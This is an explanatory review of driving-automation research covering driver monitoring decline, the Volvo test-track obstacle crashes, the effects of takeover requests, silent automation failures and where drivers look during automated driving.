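The experiment also bears on whether monitoring fails because it is boring or because it is exhausting. Drivers missed more hazards when cars appeared more often and when they could not predict which side the next car would be on. Greenlee and colleagues take this as evidence for exhaustion, since a busier task should have helped drivers who were merely bored. But their theory also predicts a steeper decline over time in the harder versions, and the decline was not significantly steeper. The experiment may have been too small to detect a difference, so the question remains open. The answer matters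 in practice because giving drivers more to do might help if they are bored but would make things worse if they are exhausted.

These experiments measured button presses, not steering or braking, and few real drivers have to judge 15 or 30 cars a minute. The car also failed often. A dangerous vehicle that it could not detect appeared on average every 38 or 75 seconds, so participants had no reason to believe that the automation could manage alone. The results therefore show that watchfulness can decline even when failures are frequent, but not what happens to a driver who has never seen the automation fail.

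### Growing confidence

Confidence that nothing will happen is the hardest of the three changes to isolate, partly because it can be reasonable. Laplace's rule of succession, a classic rule for estimating an unknown risk, puts the chance of a fault in the next minute at 1/(n + 2) after n minutes without one. That is 1 in 7 after 5 minutes and 1 in 62 after an hour. Drivers don't calculate this, but it shows that a driver who is neither tired nor careless can still expect trouble much less after an hour.

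In an experiment, a long wait can have the opposite effect, because participants in a simulator can guess that the researchers have planned an event, and some may expect it more as time passes. The test-track drivers knew in advance that the car would ask them to take over. Experiments on a single long drive could therefore underestimate the effect of confidence in everyday use.

Confidence can grow over several days, but drowsiness largely disappears after a night's sleep. Researchers could therefore separate their effects by giving people many short, fault-free drives on different days and staging the first failure five minutes into a drive, when they are well rested. A second group would have the same number of drives but with occasional failures. If the first group responded worse, neither drowsiness nor a long spell of monitoring would explain it, but the second group's practice with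 takeovers still might. Researchers could reduce that problem by giving the second group earlier failures of a different kind that need a different response.

Adding an hour-long version of the final drive would produce four groups, with a short or a long wait and with or without earlier failures. If the longer wait made takeovers worse by the same amount whether or not drivers had seen a failure, fatigue or declining watchfulness would be the likelier cause. If it had a larger effect on drivers who had never seen one, confidence would be the likelier cause. Bourrelly and colleagues compared short and long waits only in people who had recently taken over. The experiment with 52 drivers allowed a comparison of waits before the first takeover request, but had no matching groups with earlier experience.

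## Why do some drivers crash into an obstacle they are looking at?

Some drivers crash into an obstacle in plain view because they expect the car to avoid it. The main evidence is a Volvo test-track study in which 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit a balloon car or a garbage bag after half an hour of nearly perfect automated driving. They were facing the road ahead, so looking away cannot explain the crashes. Their late reactions and their own accounts suggest that they trusted the car too much. But nearly half of them also said they had not noticed the obstacle at first, and a newer simulator study found that people act late even when told that the car cannot detect hazards.

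### Three experiments on a test track

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (*Automation Expectation Mismatch*, 2018) tested 106 Volvo Cars employees, none of whom developed automated driving or worked as test drivers. Each participant followed a robot-controlled car for 30 minutes on an otherwise empty track before it moved out of the lane and revealed an obstacle. The researchers had told participants to supervise their own car throughout and that they could steer or brake whenever they wanted.

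| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 30 | 16 | 60 |
| Instructions | Brief | Two-page manual on the car's limits | 30 minutes of training, with videos |
| Reminders | None | To watch the road | To watch the road, and for half the drivers also to hold the wheel |
| Obstacle | Balloon car | Garbage bag | Balloon car or garbage bag |
| Did the car brake for it? | Yes | No | No |
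| Crashes | None | 5 | 16 |

Experiment 1 tested how people supervise a very reliable car when they know little about its limits. The instructions said the car could drive itself for the whole trip, and drivers had to keep their hands off the wheel. If they did nothing, the car braked two seconds before it would have hit the balloon car. Only 6 of the 30 drivers steered, and only one of them did so before the car braked. Two of the six did not know they had steered. Another ten drivers did not intervene but said they had felt an impulse to brake or steer. Among the 16 who reported neither acting nor feeling an impulse to act, including the two who had steered without knowing it, the most common explanation was that they trusted the car. One driver had fallen asleep and, when asked to press the brake after the car had stopped, pressed the accelerator.

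Many drivers in Experiment 1 may have been about to act when the car braked, so this result doesn't mean that 29 of the 30 would have crashed. The car braked only about a second after the obstacle came into full view. In Experiment 3, where the car never braked, the typical driver started steering about 1.5 seconds before reaching the obstacle, and most drivers still avoided it.

In Experiment 2, the car did not brake for the obstacle, a garbage bag. Its manual stressed that the driver was responsible for safety, and a message appeared if the driver looked away for too long. After 15 minutes, the car drifted into the next lane. Six of the 16 drivers did nothing, and the car eventually steered back by itself. Fifteen minutes later, five drivers hit the bag. None of the five had touched the wheel in the 15 seconds before the collision, whereas all 11 who avoided the bag had taken hold of the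 wheel in the last five seconds before reaching it.

Experiment 3 gave drivers much more explicit preparation. Between a day and two weeks beforehand, most attended a class where they learned that the car could not detect objects on the road. They watched a video of this situation, with instructions to brake or steer around the object. Even so, 16 of the 60 drivers crashed.

The overall crash rate of 28% is based on 76 drivers, so it is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. It also applies only to this event, in which drivers had very little time once the car in front moved aside.

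### The last eleven seconds

Pipkorn and colleagues reviewed the videos of all 76 drivers from Experiments 2 and 3. The obstacle first came into view as the car rounded a curve and came over a crest, about 206 metres and 11 seconds before the car would reach it. At about 8 seconds, the road straightened and the car in front hid the obstacle again. That car began to swerve at 3.5 seconds, and the obstacle was fully visible at 2.5 seconds, about 50 metres away.

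Drivers therefore had an early glimpse of about three seconds, then several seconds to prepare. The typical driver first showed surprise about 7.5 seconds before reaching the obstacle, well before the car in front swerved, but did not steer until the last two seconds.

The table gives median times in seconds before the car reached the obstacle. The trust groups are based on ratings drivers gave after the event.

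| Group | First sign of surprise | Hands on wheel | Start of steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust (46 drivers) | 7.6 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Low trust (26 drivers) | 7.3 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Told to hold the wheel (30 drivers) | 7.5 | – | 1.3 |
| Free to let go (30 drivers) | 7.6 | – | 1.6 |

High-trust and low-trust drivers noticed something at about the same time, but the high-trust drivers steered 0.8 seconds later. At 70 km/h, a car travels about 16 metres in that time. The times for putting hands on the wheel exclude drivers who were already holding it.

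The drivers who crashed reacted later at every step than those who did not. A third never touched the wheel, about half never steered, and none braked. All 55 who avoided the obstacle had started steering with at least a second to spare, and six of them also braked.

The drivers who crashed showed surprise later than those who didn't, so some of them were apparently slower to recognise a problem, as well as slower to act on it. Their late surprise is more informative than their late steering because it came before the crash was unavoidable. Late steering explains little by itself, since any driver who steers too late will crash.

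In Experiment 3, eight of 30 drivers hit the balloon car and eight of 30 hit the bag, but fewer of those who hit the bag had steered. All but one of the drivers who met the balloon car steered, so at least seven of the eight who hit it had tried to avoid it but were too late. Five of the eight who hit the bag never steered. Some of them may not have thought a garbage bag was worth avoiding, especially on a test track.

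Drivers also showed surprise two seconds earlier when the obstacle was the balloon car, probably because it was larger, but they did not steer significantly earlier. This suggests that many were waiting to see what their own car would do.

### Hands on the wheel

Many cars check that the driver is holding the steering wheel, on the assumption that a driver who is physically ready will act sooner. Experiment 3 tested this by giving half the drivers a message if they let go of the wheel for more than five seconds, and adding a sound after ten. The reminders worked, and 28 of these 30 drivers had their hands on the wheel before the obstacle came into view.

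Drivers who had to keep their hands on the wheel did not steer earlier or crash less often than drivers who were free to let go. Nine of the 30 in the hands-on group crashed, compared with seven of the 30 in the other group. Of the nine in the hands-on group who crashed, seven had been holding the wheel.

With only 30 drivers in each group, the comparison could have missed a moderate benefit. The results are compatible with a crash rate anywhere from about 16 percentage points lower to 29 points higher. They do show that holding the wheel is not enough to prevent crashes.

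Holding the wheel might help more when the steering goes wrong, since a driver who feels the wheel turn the wrong way may counter-steer by reflex. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an experiment by Llaneras, Cannon and Green (2017) in which the car drifted out of its lane without warning. More drivers intervened successfully if the car had told them to hold the wheel whenever they ignored reminders to watch the road.

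### Waiting for the car to act

After the event, drivers rated how far they had trusted the car to handle it, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). All 21 drivers who crashed were among the 46 who gave high ratings. None of the drivers who gave low ratings crashed, nor did the four who gave middle ratings. If trust and crashing were unrelated, a split this clean would occur about two times in a million.

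The drivers' own explanations agree with the ratings. Gustavsson and colleagues analysed the interviews in *What were they thinking?* (2018). Pipkorn and colleagues report that, in this analysis, 95% of the drivers who crashed had expected the car to act, although the researchers had told them that it might not. About three-quarters of those who crashed realised too late that they had to act, or never realised it.

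One driver who hit the bag was about to steer but held back, thinking the car would do it. Others pointed to the previous half hour, in which the car had kept its lane and its distance without a mistake. Their trust was understandable, but a car can be excellent at following another vehicle and still be unable to detect a stationary object, so half an hour of following was almost no evidence that it could detect one.

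Victor and colleagues suggest that trust built up during a drive can override what people learned beforehand. That would explain why drivers who had been shown the problem once, in a video, could still be caught off guard by it after watching the car succeed for 30 minutes.

Some crashes do not fit this account. Three of the drivers who crashed in Experiment 3 said they had realised early that they needed to intervene. Two of the five who crashed in Experiment 2 said they had deliberately chosen not to intervene, and some participants remarked that hitting the target in a controlled test was probably not dangerous. Such drivers might behave differently on a public road.

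### How expectation could delay a response

Pipkorn and colleagues explain the delay with predictive processing, a theory from neuroscience. *Great expectations* (Engström, Bärgman and colleagues, 2018) applies it to driving. According to the theory, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and responds to the prediction error, which is the difference between the predicted and actual input. It can reduce this error by revising the prediction or by acting to make the prediction come true.

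A driver following another car at a steady distance expects it to stay the same size in view. If the car ahead starts to look larger, an effect called looming, the mismatch is a prediction error. The driver can accept that the gap is closing or brake to restore it.

Someone who expects the automation to brake can tolerate more looming, because a car that is about to brake also gets closer to the obstacle first. In simplified form, the driver adds up evidence over time at a rate of

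- gain × (observed looming − expected looming)

and acts when the total reaches a threshold. The gain is how strongly the driver responds to a given error. Higher expected looming or a lower gain would both delay the response.

In *How Do Drivers Respond to Silent Automation Failures?* (2020), Bianchi Piccinini, Lehtonen and colleagues built a model of each kind and tested them in a driving simulator. Some drivers used ordinary cruise control, which only holds a set speed. Others used adaptive cruise control, which normally also slows down for the car ahead but here failed without warning. The drivers with adaptive cruise control took longer to brake. The system controlled the speed in both groups, so having a foot off the pedal probably doesn't explain the difference. It is more likely that the drivers with adaptive cruise control braked later because only they had reason to expect the car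 to brake.

Waiting is especially costly because looming grows slowly at first and then very fast. For an obstacle of width *W*, approached at a constant speed *v* and *T* seconds away, the angle it fills in the driver's view grows at a rate of about

- *W* / (*v* × *T*²)

Halving the remaining time therefore quadruples the looming. In the Volvo experiments, the typical low-trust driver started steering with 1.91 seconds left and the typical high-trust driver with 1.10. By the formula, looming is (1.91 / 1.10)² = 3.0 times as strong at the later point. A driver who waits for three times as much evidence loses 0.81 seconds, over 40% of the 1.91 seconds left.

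The theory also predicts that a warning would help by making drivers look for the problem sooner. *The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020) reports that nobody crashed in a similar track event that followed a takeover request.

This explanation fits other results less well. A larger obstacle produces more looming at the same distance, so drivers should have steered earlier for the balloon car than for the bag, but there was no measurable difference. This may be because the obstacle was fully visible for only 2.5 seconds, which left little time for a difference to appear.

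A bigger problem is that 25 of the 46 high-trust drivers did not crash. If they had the same expectation as the drivers who did, something else must explain why only some crashed. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that the crashers may have been following the general situation without tracking the distance to the car ahead, or may have had a lower gain. Both are possible, but a theory that can be adjusted in so many ways is hard to disprove. Victor and colleagues describe this interpretation as untested.

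### Other explanations for the crashes

Drivers rated their trust in the car after they had hit or avoided the obstacle, so the outcome may have influenced their ratings. A driver who crashed without reacting might explain it by saying they had trusted the car, while one who steered in time may conclude that they never trusted it much. The bias could also run the other way, since watching the car hit something should reduce trust in it. Pipkorn and colleagues accept that their results show an association and not a cause.

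Two other findings do not depend on hindsight. Pipkorn and colleagues cite Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018), who influenced drivers' trust by how they introduced the system and found more collisions when trust was high. Tivesten, Victor and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, found that drivers who crashed had looked at the road differently from those who did not during the half hour before the event.

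Some drivers may also have looked towards the obstacle without taking it in. Ten of the 21 drivers who crashed said they had not noticed it before the car in front swerved, and one more was unsure, although their eyes had been on the road when it first came into view. Psychologists call it inattentional blindness when a person misses something visible because their attention is elsewhere. Victor and colleagues think the drivers were paying attention but predicted wrongly. Their measurements cannot show which explanation is right, because the researchers counted any look through the windscreen in the direction of travel as eyes on the road, even if the driver was gazing at the back of the car in front.

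Both explanations can be true. A driver who is sure the car will handle any hazard has less reason to examine a distant shape at the roadside. Drivers who first noticed the obstacle when the car in front swerved had so little time left that any hesitation used up most of it.

The test conditions may have encouraged misplaced trust. The car had followed the one in front for half an hour, so it was natural to assume it would also follow that car around an obstacle. Four drivers in Experiment 1 said they had wanted it to do this. Having a safety driver on board and working for the manufacturer, as all the participants did, may also have made them more trusting. However, the empty road made the obstacle easier to avoid than it would be in traffic, where a driver has to check the next lane before steering into it.

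The experiments also had no group that drove manually, so they cannot show how many of the crashes the automation caused. Some people might have hit a suddenly revealed obstacle in an ordinary car too. And since everyone drove for 30 minutes, we cannot tell whether fewer would have crashed after five minutes.

The experiments also provide little evidence on whether a second takeover would have gone better. The drivers in Experiment 3 met only one event. Those in Experiment 2 had already experienced the lane drift, and 5 of 16 still hit the bag. In Experiment 3, 4 of the 15 drivers who met the bag with their hands free hit it. They had experienced no earlier failure but had received more thorough training. Victor and colleagues suggest that one kind of failure may not prepare drivers for another, or that trust recovers within 15 minutes. The drift may even have increased some people's trust,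 because the six drivers who ignored it saw the car correct itself.

### Drivers who know the car cannot detect hazards

If misplaced trust fully explained the crashes, drivers who expected no help from the car should respond as quickly as in manual driving. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) partly tests this. The 48 participants drove through a simulated town at 30 mph, both manually and with an automated system that let them take their hands off the wheel. The researchers told them that the system could not detect or respond to any hazard.

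Each participant completed four drives of about nine minutes each, two by day and two at night, and met a possible hazard about once a minute. In half of these events, a pedestrian stepped into the road or an oncoming car turned across the driver's path. In the other half, the pedestrian stopped at the kerb or the car waited.

Eye tracking showed that drivers looked at the real hazards just as early with automation as without it, but they braked or steered later. The table shows the average timing of their first response relative to when the hazard developed.

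| Hazard | Manual driving | Automated driving | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian from the left | 0.58 s before | 0.39 s after | 0.97 s |
| Pedestrian from the right | 0.02 s after | 0.66 s after | 0.64 s |
| Oncoming car turning | 1.64 s before | 0.59 s before | 1.05 s |

People driving manually often slowed down before they knew whether a pedestrian would cross. With automation, they were more likely to wait and see, and less likely to respond to pedestrians who stayed on the pavement. This avoids some unnecessary braking but leaves less time when a pedestrian does step out. When a pedestrian came from the left after dark, drivers using automation first responded about 2.7 seconds before a potential collision, compared with 3.5 seconds in manual driving.

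This delay is unlikely to be a first-failure effect. Each participant experienced 24 events, so drivers had plenty of opportunity to learn that the car would not react. Lee and colleagues also found that most of their measures did not change over those events.

The eye-tracking data are also better evidence than the Volvo videos that people can look at a hazard in good time and still act late. But looking at a hazard does not guarantee understanding it, and the first glance may have been too brief to judge what a pedestrian was about to do.

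Part of the delay may be physical, since drivers had to move their hands to the wheel or a foot to the brake. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Hussain and colleagues in which people responded faster to silent failures with their hands on the wheel than with their hands off. Having their hands on the wheel did not make the Volvo drivers respond faster, perhaps because most had several seconds between first noticing something and having to steer.

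The simulator instructions may also have encouraged participants to wait. They had to keep the automation on as much as possible, and braking or steering switched it off. When a pedestrian might still stop at the kerb, waiting was a reasonable way to follow that instruction. Manual drivers didn't have this reason to wait, since they could ease off the accelerator without switching anything off.

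## Does a takeover request prevent late and missing responses?

Nearly all drivers respond to a takeover request, and they usually respond in time if it comes several seconds before the hazard. On the Volvo test track, none of the 33 drivers who received a request crashed, although more than a quarter of unwarned drivers had hit the same obstacle. But a car cannot warn of a hazard it has not detected, and drivers used to reliable warnings may still wait for one.

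### The same obstacle, with a warning

In *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses*, Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022) repeated the balloon-car event with 56 Volvo employees and could analyse 48 of them. As before, the car in front moved aside after 30 minutes and revealed the obstacle about three seconds ahead.

Two groups rode in a Wizard-of-Oz vehicle that simulated conditional automation, so they were free to read or use a phone. One group received a takeover request 18 seconds before the car would reach the obstacle, and the other 9 seconds before. A third group steered for themselves with adaptive cruise control on and received no request.

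The request was a tone and a message that the autopilot was ending. To take over, drivers had to hold down two buttons on the steering wheel, and a voice then told them to drive. They had practised this several times beforehand.

| | Request at 18 s | Request at 9 s | Adaptive cruise control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 16 | 17 | 15 |
| Hand on wheel, after request | 2.7 s | 2.7 s | – |
| Automation off, after request | 5.0 s | 4.4 s | – |
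| Saw the obstacle before the car in front moved | 12 | 6 | 15 |
| Began steering, before reaching the obstacle | 3.2 s | 2.5 s | 2.8 s |
| Peak sideways acceleration | 1.5 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² | 2.1 m/s² |
| Crashes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the earlier Volvo experiment, 8 of 30 drivers who were supervising partial automation hit the balloon car. None of the 33 warned drivers in the later experiment crashed. If both groups had faced the same risk, all eight crashes would have fallen in the unwarned group only about 1.5 times in 1,000, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the experiments differed in more than the warning, and the drivers with adaptive cruise control avoided the obstacle without a warning.

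### Knowing who is driving

Pipkorn and colleagues think the request worked because it made clear who was responsible. When asked afterwards, 32 of the 33 warned drivers said they had realised they needed to act. Most of the drivers who crashed without a warning had not realised this in time.

Drivers given a general instruction have to work out when it applies, whereas a takeover request signals when to take over. In this experiment, drivers also had to switch the automation off themselves. All 33 had done so and had their hands on the wheel before the car in front moved aside, so none of them could wait for the automation to act. Only 6 of the 17 drivers with the later request had already seen the obstacle, but all 17 said they had understood that avoiding it was up to them.

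The same reasoning could explain why no one using adaptive cruise control crashed. Those drivers had been steering for half an hour and had no reason to expect the car to steer around anything. The drivers with partial automation had spent that time watching the car steer itself.

Hindsight may have biased the drivers' answers. The experiment also tested people who were already driving manually when the hazard appeared. A request that comes at the same time as the hazard is a harder test.

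### Two estimates of the average effect

In experiments that tested takeovers both with and without a request, Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over an average of 0.58 seconds faster with one. This is about a fifth of the average takeover time in their data.

The 0.58-second figure probably understates how much an early request can help. Zhang and colleagues excluded experiments in which the request and the hazard came at different moments, because they could not tell whether drivers had responded to the request or the hazard. The figure therefore mainly describes requests that come just as the hazard appears. Drivers also responded 1.41 seconds faster to a sound or a vibration than to a purely visual request, though each of these comparisons rests on five studies at most.

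Sekadakis and Yannis's meta-analysis of 51 studies gives a much larger estimate, associating takeover requests with 64.7% shorter takeover times. Sekadakis's *Safety Assessment and Behaviour Modelling of Take-Over Dynamics in Automated Driving* gives the regression equation, in which a term called "Driver Alert" subtracts 4.08 seconds from the predicted takeover time. Since 4.08 seconds is 64.7% of 6.3 seconds, the percentage is a reduction from a starting point more than twice as long as the average takeover time in Zhang's data.

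An example shows how much depends on this starting point. For drivers with an average age of 35, a 7-second time budget and two lanes in each direction, with all other terms at zero, the equation gives

- 3.080 + 0.034 × 35 + 0.111 × 7 + 0.898 × 2 = 6.84 seconds

without an alert, and 2.76 seconds with one. The second figure is realistic. The first would leave the average driver almost no time to avoid a collision, and it is far above the 2.40 seconds that Zhang and colleagues found across 34 averages from experiments without a request.

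The two analyses also make different comparisons. Zhang's 0.58 seconds comes from comparing drivers with and without a request in the same experiment. The Athens regression also compares drivers across experiments, which differ in many other ways. In Zhang's data, comparing across experiments reverses the result, with an average of 2.75 seconds with a request and 2.40 without. Experiments without requests more often involved partial automation, in which drivers are already supposed to be watching the road.

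A regression can adjust for such differences only if it includes them, and the Athens equation has no term for non-driving tasks. It also predicts that urgent takeovers are 2.3 seconds slower, whereas Zhang and colleagues found them to be faster. "Driver Alert" may also measure something other than the presence of a request, because Sekadakis lists "driver alertness" among the influences on takeover time. The 0.58 seconds is therefore the better estimate of an alarm's effect when all else is equal.

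Shorter takeover times in the 51 studies were also associated with harsher acceleration and less steady lane keeping, according to NRSO, the Athens university's road safety observatory.

### How early the request comes

On the test track, an extra nine seconds of warning hardly changed how long drivers took to get ready. They switched off the automation 0.58 seconds later on average (coincidentally the same figure as Zhang's), and the data are compatible with no difference. Based on McDonald and colleagues' estimate of how time budgets affect takeover time, the delay would have been 2.43 seconds.

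Pipkorn and colleagues suggest a reason for the gap. In most simulator experiments, the hazard is already visible when the request comes and drivers take over by braking or steering, so those with more time can wait until they need to act. The drivers on the track had no visible hazard to wait for, and had to press the buttons before they could do anything else.

Drivers with the early request took about as long to get ready as the others, so they could use the extra seconds to look around. Twice as many of them spotted the obstacle before the car in front moved. They also slowed down slightly, began steering earlier and swerved less sharply. Pipkorn and colleagues attribute this to precautionary braking. The braking counts in their results contradict this explanation, probably because the labels were swapped, but the speed measurements support it.

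The request itself distracted drivers, and the later request left them less time to recover. Drivers looked at the dashboard about 0.8 seconds after the request, but those with the later request took an average of 3.4 seconds to look at the road. Some were still glancing away when the car in front began to move. This may be why they started steering about 0.3 seconds later than the drivers with adaptive cruise control, although that difference is uncertain.

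The delay is still small compared with the simulator results of Gold, Damböck and colleagues. Their drivers steered later than manual drivers, by 0.86 seconds with a 5-second time budget and 1.47 seconds with a 7-second one. They also braked or swerved two to three times as hard. In that experiment, the obstacle appeared at the same time as the request. The track experiment had no time budget shorter than 9 seconds, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the longer warning and how much from drivers getting the request before the hazard appeared.

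Even 9 seconds may be too short for some people. Three drivers with the early request needed 10 seconds or more to switch off the automation. Two pressed the buttons incorrectly and had to try again. The third had both feet up on the seat and was using a phone and a notebook. With the later request, all three would have reached the obstacle before they had control of the car. If about 1 driver in 11 is this slow whenever the request comes, a group of 17 would include no such driver about one time in five. Luck may therefore partly explain the 9-second group's clean record.

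Other experiments support longer warnings. *Beyond mere take-over requests* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) cites one in which almost everyone crashed with a time budget of 2 seconds, and another in which people's understanding of the traffic situation kept improving for up to 20 seconds. *Human factors implications of vehicle automation* (Merat and de Waard, 2014) describes a simulator study in which drivers' lane-keeping was erratic for the first 10 to 15 seconds after automation and took about 40 seconds to settle.

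The early request would be hard to give on a real road because the hazard would still be far away. At 70 km/h, a car 18 seconds from an obstacle is 350 metres away, much farther than the distance at which the balloon car first came into view on the test track. The automated car would need information from elsewhere, such as a message from another vehicle.

### When drivers wait for a signal that never comes

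A car may be unable to predict that a pedestrian is about to step out, but its map can show where the crossings are. Lu and colleagues therefore tested a monitoring request, a signal for drivers to watch the road but not yet take over.

A simulator study analysed 38 drivers, who played a game on a tablet while the automated car took them through town at 50 km/h. On one drive, they received a monitoring request 12 seconds before each of five zebra crossings. At two of the crossings, pedestrians walked out from behind an obstruction, and a takeover request followed with a time budget of 5 seconds. On another drive, they received only the takeover requests. The order of these two drives varied between participants.

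Drivers began braking 1.86 seconds after the takeover request when a monitoring request came first, compared with 2.30 seconds when they had no earlier signal. With the earlier signal, they already had a hand on the wheel, on average, when the takeover request came. Lu and colleagues calculate that the extra 0.44 seconds of hard braking would slow the car by another 13 km/h. Across both drives, drivers braked after 150 of 151 takeover requests. In the remaining case, the driver deliberately waited to see whether the car would brake by itself, and hit a pedestrian.

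On a third drive, which always came last, the car issued monitoring requests at three crossings. The first two crossings were empty. At the third, pedestrians stepped out, but the car did not issue a takeover request.

| Event after a monitoring request | Start of braking, after pedestrian appeared | Smallest time to collision | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First takeover request | 2.06 s | 2.75 s | 0 of 38 |
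| Second takeover request | 1.82 s | 2.91 s | 0 of 38 |
| No takeover request | 2.37 s | 1.98 s | 3 of 38 |

The three drivers who crashed were looking at the road with their hands on the wheel, but never braked. All three said they had been relying on the takeover request. The researchers had told all the drivers that a request would come only if the car detected the event, but until then they had received one in every critical situation, once in training and four times on the earlier drives. Five reliable warnings in one session were apparently enough to make some drivers rely on the alarm instead of responding to the pedestrians.

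The averages in the last row leave out the three crashes, so they make the result look better than it was. The fixed order probably also makes the harm look smaller, because drivers had been improving with practice.

The other 35 drivers braked 0.55 seconds later than after the second takeover request, but this alone does not prove that they trusted the warning too much. They may have been slower simply because no alarm sounded. Zhang and colleagues found almost the same difference between takeovers with and without a request. The interviews are better evidence of misplaced reliance, but they cover only the three drivers who crashed. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a second group that had received only monitoring requests from the start. If those drivers braked sooner for the same pedestrians, the earlier takeover requests would explain the delay.

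Warning drivers more often can make them take the warnings less seriously. Lu and colleagues cite two experiments in which frequent unnecessary warnings had this effect. In their own experiment, drivers still responded to monitoring requests at empty crossings, but the experiment lasted only about 90 minutes.

### Silent failures in the simulator

Without an alert, drivers have to notice the failure themselves. Louw, Kuo and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers’ responses and glance patterns after silent automation*, with 30 people in a moving simulator at 70 mph. The automation switched itself off 12 times per person, with no sound and only a tiny movement of the steering. A symbol on the dashboard changed, but drivers had to look at it to notice.

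Drivers took back control in all 360 cases, typically within about two seconds, which is as fast as many responses to a takeover request. However, the researchers had told them that the automation would fail without warning, and failures came every one to three minutes. The experiment shows that people can detect a subtle malfunction when they expect one.

In 50 of 356 cases, about one in seven, drivers did not detect the problem soon enough to keep the centre of the car from crossing into another lane. Of these 50, 35 happened while drivers were also searching for arrows on a touchscreen, a task that slowed their takeovers by about 0.7 seconds. Drivers responded faster in bends than on straight roads, probably because the car visibly went off course, but they also left their lane more often in bends.

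The type of failure and the level of automation also affect how well drivers respond. In *Semi-automated versus highly automated driving in critical situations caused by automation failures*, Strand, Nilsson and colleagues (2014) had 36 drivers in a moving simulator face cars that failed to slow down properly. Drivers coped worse when the car lost its braking completely than when it lost only part of it, and worse at the higher level of automation. Merat and de Waard report that more of the highly automated drives passed the point where the driver could no longer have prevented a collision. This fits the test-track results, in which people who were still steering did better than those who only supervised. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) also found that drivers' response to a steering failure depended on how severe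 the failure was and how mentally busy the drivers were.

Louw and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of first and later silent failures. Average takeover times fell from 2.21 seconds for the first failure to 1.71 for the second and 1.57 for the third. However, they counted failures separately for each of the two drives and for bends and straight roads, so each person had four "first" failures, only one of which was the first they experienced. If the other three took about 1.64 seconds, the average of the second and third failures, the very first must have taken about 3.9 seconds for the four to average 2.21. Alternatively, drivers may have become less ready each time the drive or the road changed.

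In the earlier simulator study by Nilsson, Strand and colleagues, each of 48 drivers also met two failures of adaptive cruise control, but the failures were of different kinds, so any change in the drivers' responses could reflect the type of failure as well as practice. Merat and de Waard describe a study in which people who already used adaptive cruise control outside the laboratory responded faster than newcomers when another car cut in. The experienced drivers were also older, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

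Practice does not always help. In Lee and colleagues' simulated town, most measures stayed the same over 24 hazards that came without a warning. Louw's drivers may have improved because they were learning to recognise a faint, unfamiliar movement of the car, whereas Lee's drivers already knew what a pedestrian stepping into the road looked like.

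## Where do drivers look while the automation keeps working?

Drivers look at the road less when the car drives itself, and less still as they get used to it over days or weeks. How much they look only roughly predicts how well they will take over. Some of the drivers who crashed on the Volvo test track had often looked away in the previous half hour, but others had stared ahead unusually steadily.

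### How researchers measure gaze

Researchers usually start with the share of time a driver spends looking at the road ahead, often called percent road centre. They record it with an eye tracker or go through video of the driver's face frame by frame. They don't all define "the road ahead" in the same way. Louw, Madigan and colleagues (2017), in *Were they in the loop during automated driving?*, counted only looks within a six-degree circle around the driver's most common point of gaze. Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2022), in *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*, counted any look at the road ahead. Comparisons within one study are therefore more reliable than comparisons between studies.

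The share of time drivers spend looking at the road doesn't show how long each glance away lasts. A driver who looks away for 15 seconds in a minute may have taken fifteen one-second glances or a single long one. The share is 75% either way, but at 70 km/h the car travels about 19 metres during each short glance and 290 metres during the long one. So researchers also report the length of single glances. In manual driving, glances away of more than two seconds are associated with a higher risk of crashing, as Pipkorn and colleagues note, though a shorter glance can also lead to a crash if the car ahead brakes during it.

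Some cars with partial automation remind drivers to watch the road or hold the wheel. Researchers can use the time a driver takes to comply to measure responsiveness, which they can't measure from gaze.

### When drivers may look away

Pipkorn and colleagues filmed 30 Volvo employees on a public road in Gothenburg with speed limits of 70 and 80 km/h. The participants rode in a Wizard-of-Oz vehicle and were not responsible for the driving during automation, so they could read or use a phone. Each of the four automated periods lasted four to six minutes and ended with a request to take control within six seconds. The researchers compared the last 30 seconds before each request with manual driving on the same stretches.

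| | Manual driving | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|
| Time looking at the road (median) | 75% | 41% |
| Glances away lasting 2 seconds or less | 98% | 62% |
| Longest glance away | 3.6 s | about 5 min |

Some drivers watched the road most of the time without being asked to, while others looked away for almost the whole period.

As on the test track, the takeover request drew drivers' eyes away from the road. Drivers were looking at the road in 37% of cases when the request sounded, but in only 8% one second later, because most had turned to the message on the dashboard. They took about 15 seconds to watch the road as much as they did in manual driving, and the car travelled roughly 300 metres in that time. Most takeovers take only a few seconds, so many drivers probably have control of the car well before they are paying normal attention to the road. There was a similar dip among fourteen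 people who each drove a Cadillac with hands-free partial automation for a month. The typical share of their glances that were at the road fell from 91% to 69% when the system switched itself off.

Four requests in an hour did not measurably change where the Gothenburg drivers looked. They watched the road somewhat more before the first request than before the other three, but the difference was well within chance. In the six seconds after each request, the median share of time spent watching the road was between 35% and 37%. With only 30 drivers, who varied widely, the study could have missed a modest decline. The drivers may also have done much of their settling in during practice. In another experiment with conditional automation, people's posture, glances and non-driving tasks suggested that they had become familiar with the car after about 10 minutes of automated driving.

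The decline is easier to see over several days. In *Repeated Usage of an L3 Motorway Chauffeur* (Metz, Wörle and colleagues, 2020), 31 people used conditional automation in a moving simulator on six different days. They brought their own activities, and the car gave them 15 seconds' notice before they had to take over. The table covers only the sessions of about half an hour, leaving out two deliberately monotonous 90-minute sessions.

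| Share of time with the automation on | Session 1 | Session 4 | Session 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at the road | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Doing a non-driving task with the hands | 32% | 59% | 63% |

How much drivers looked at the road levelled off after the fourth session, when their trust in the car also peaked. They still looked up about five percentage points more when the car was overtaking, so they had not lost track of the traffic altogether.

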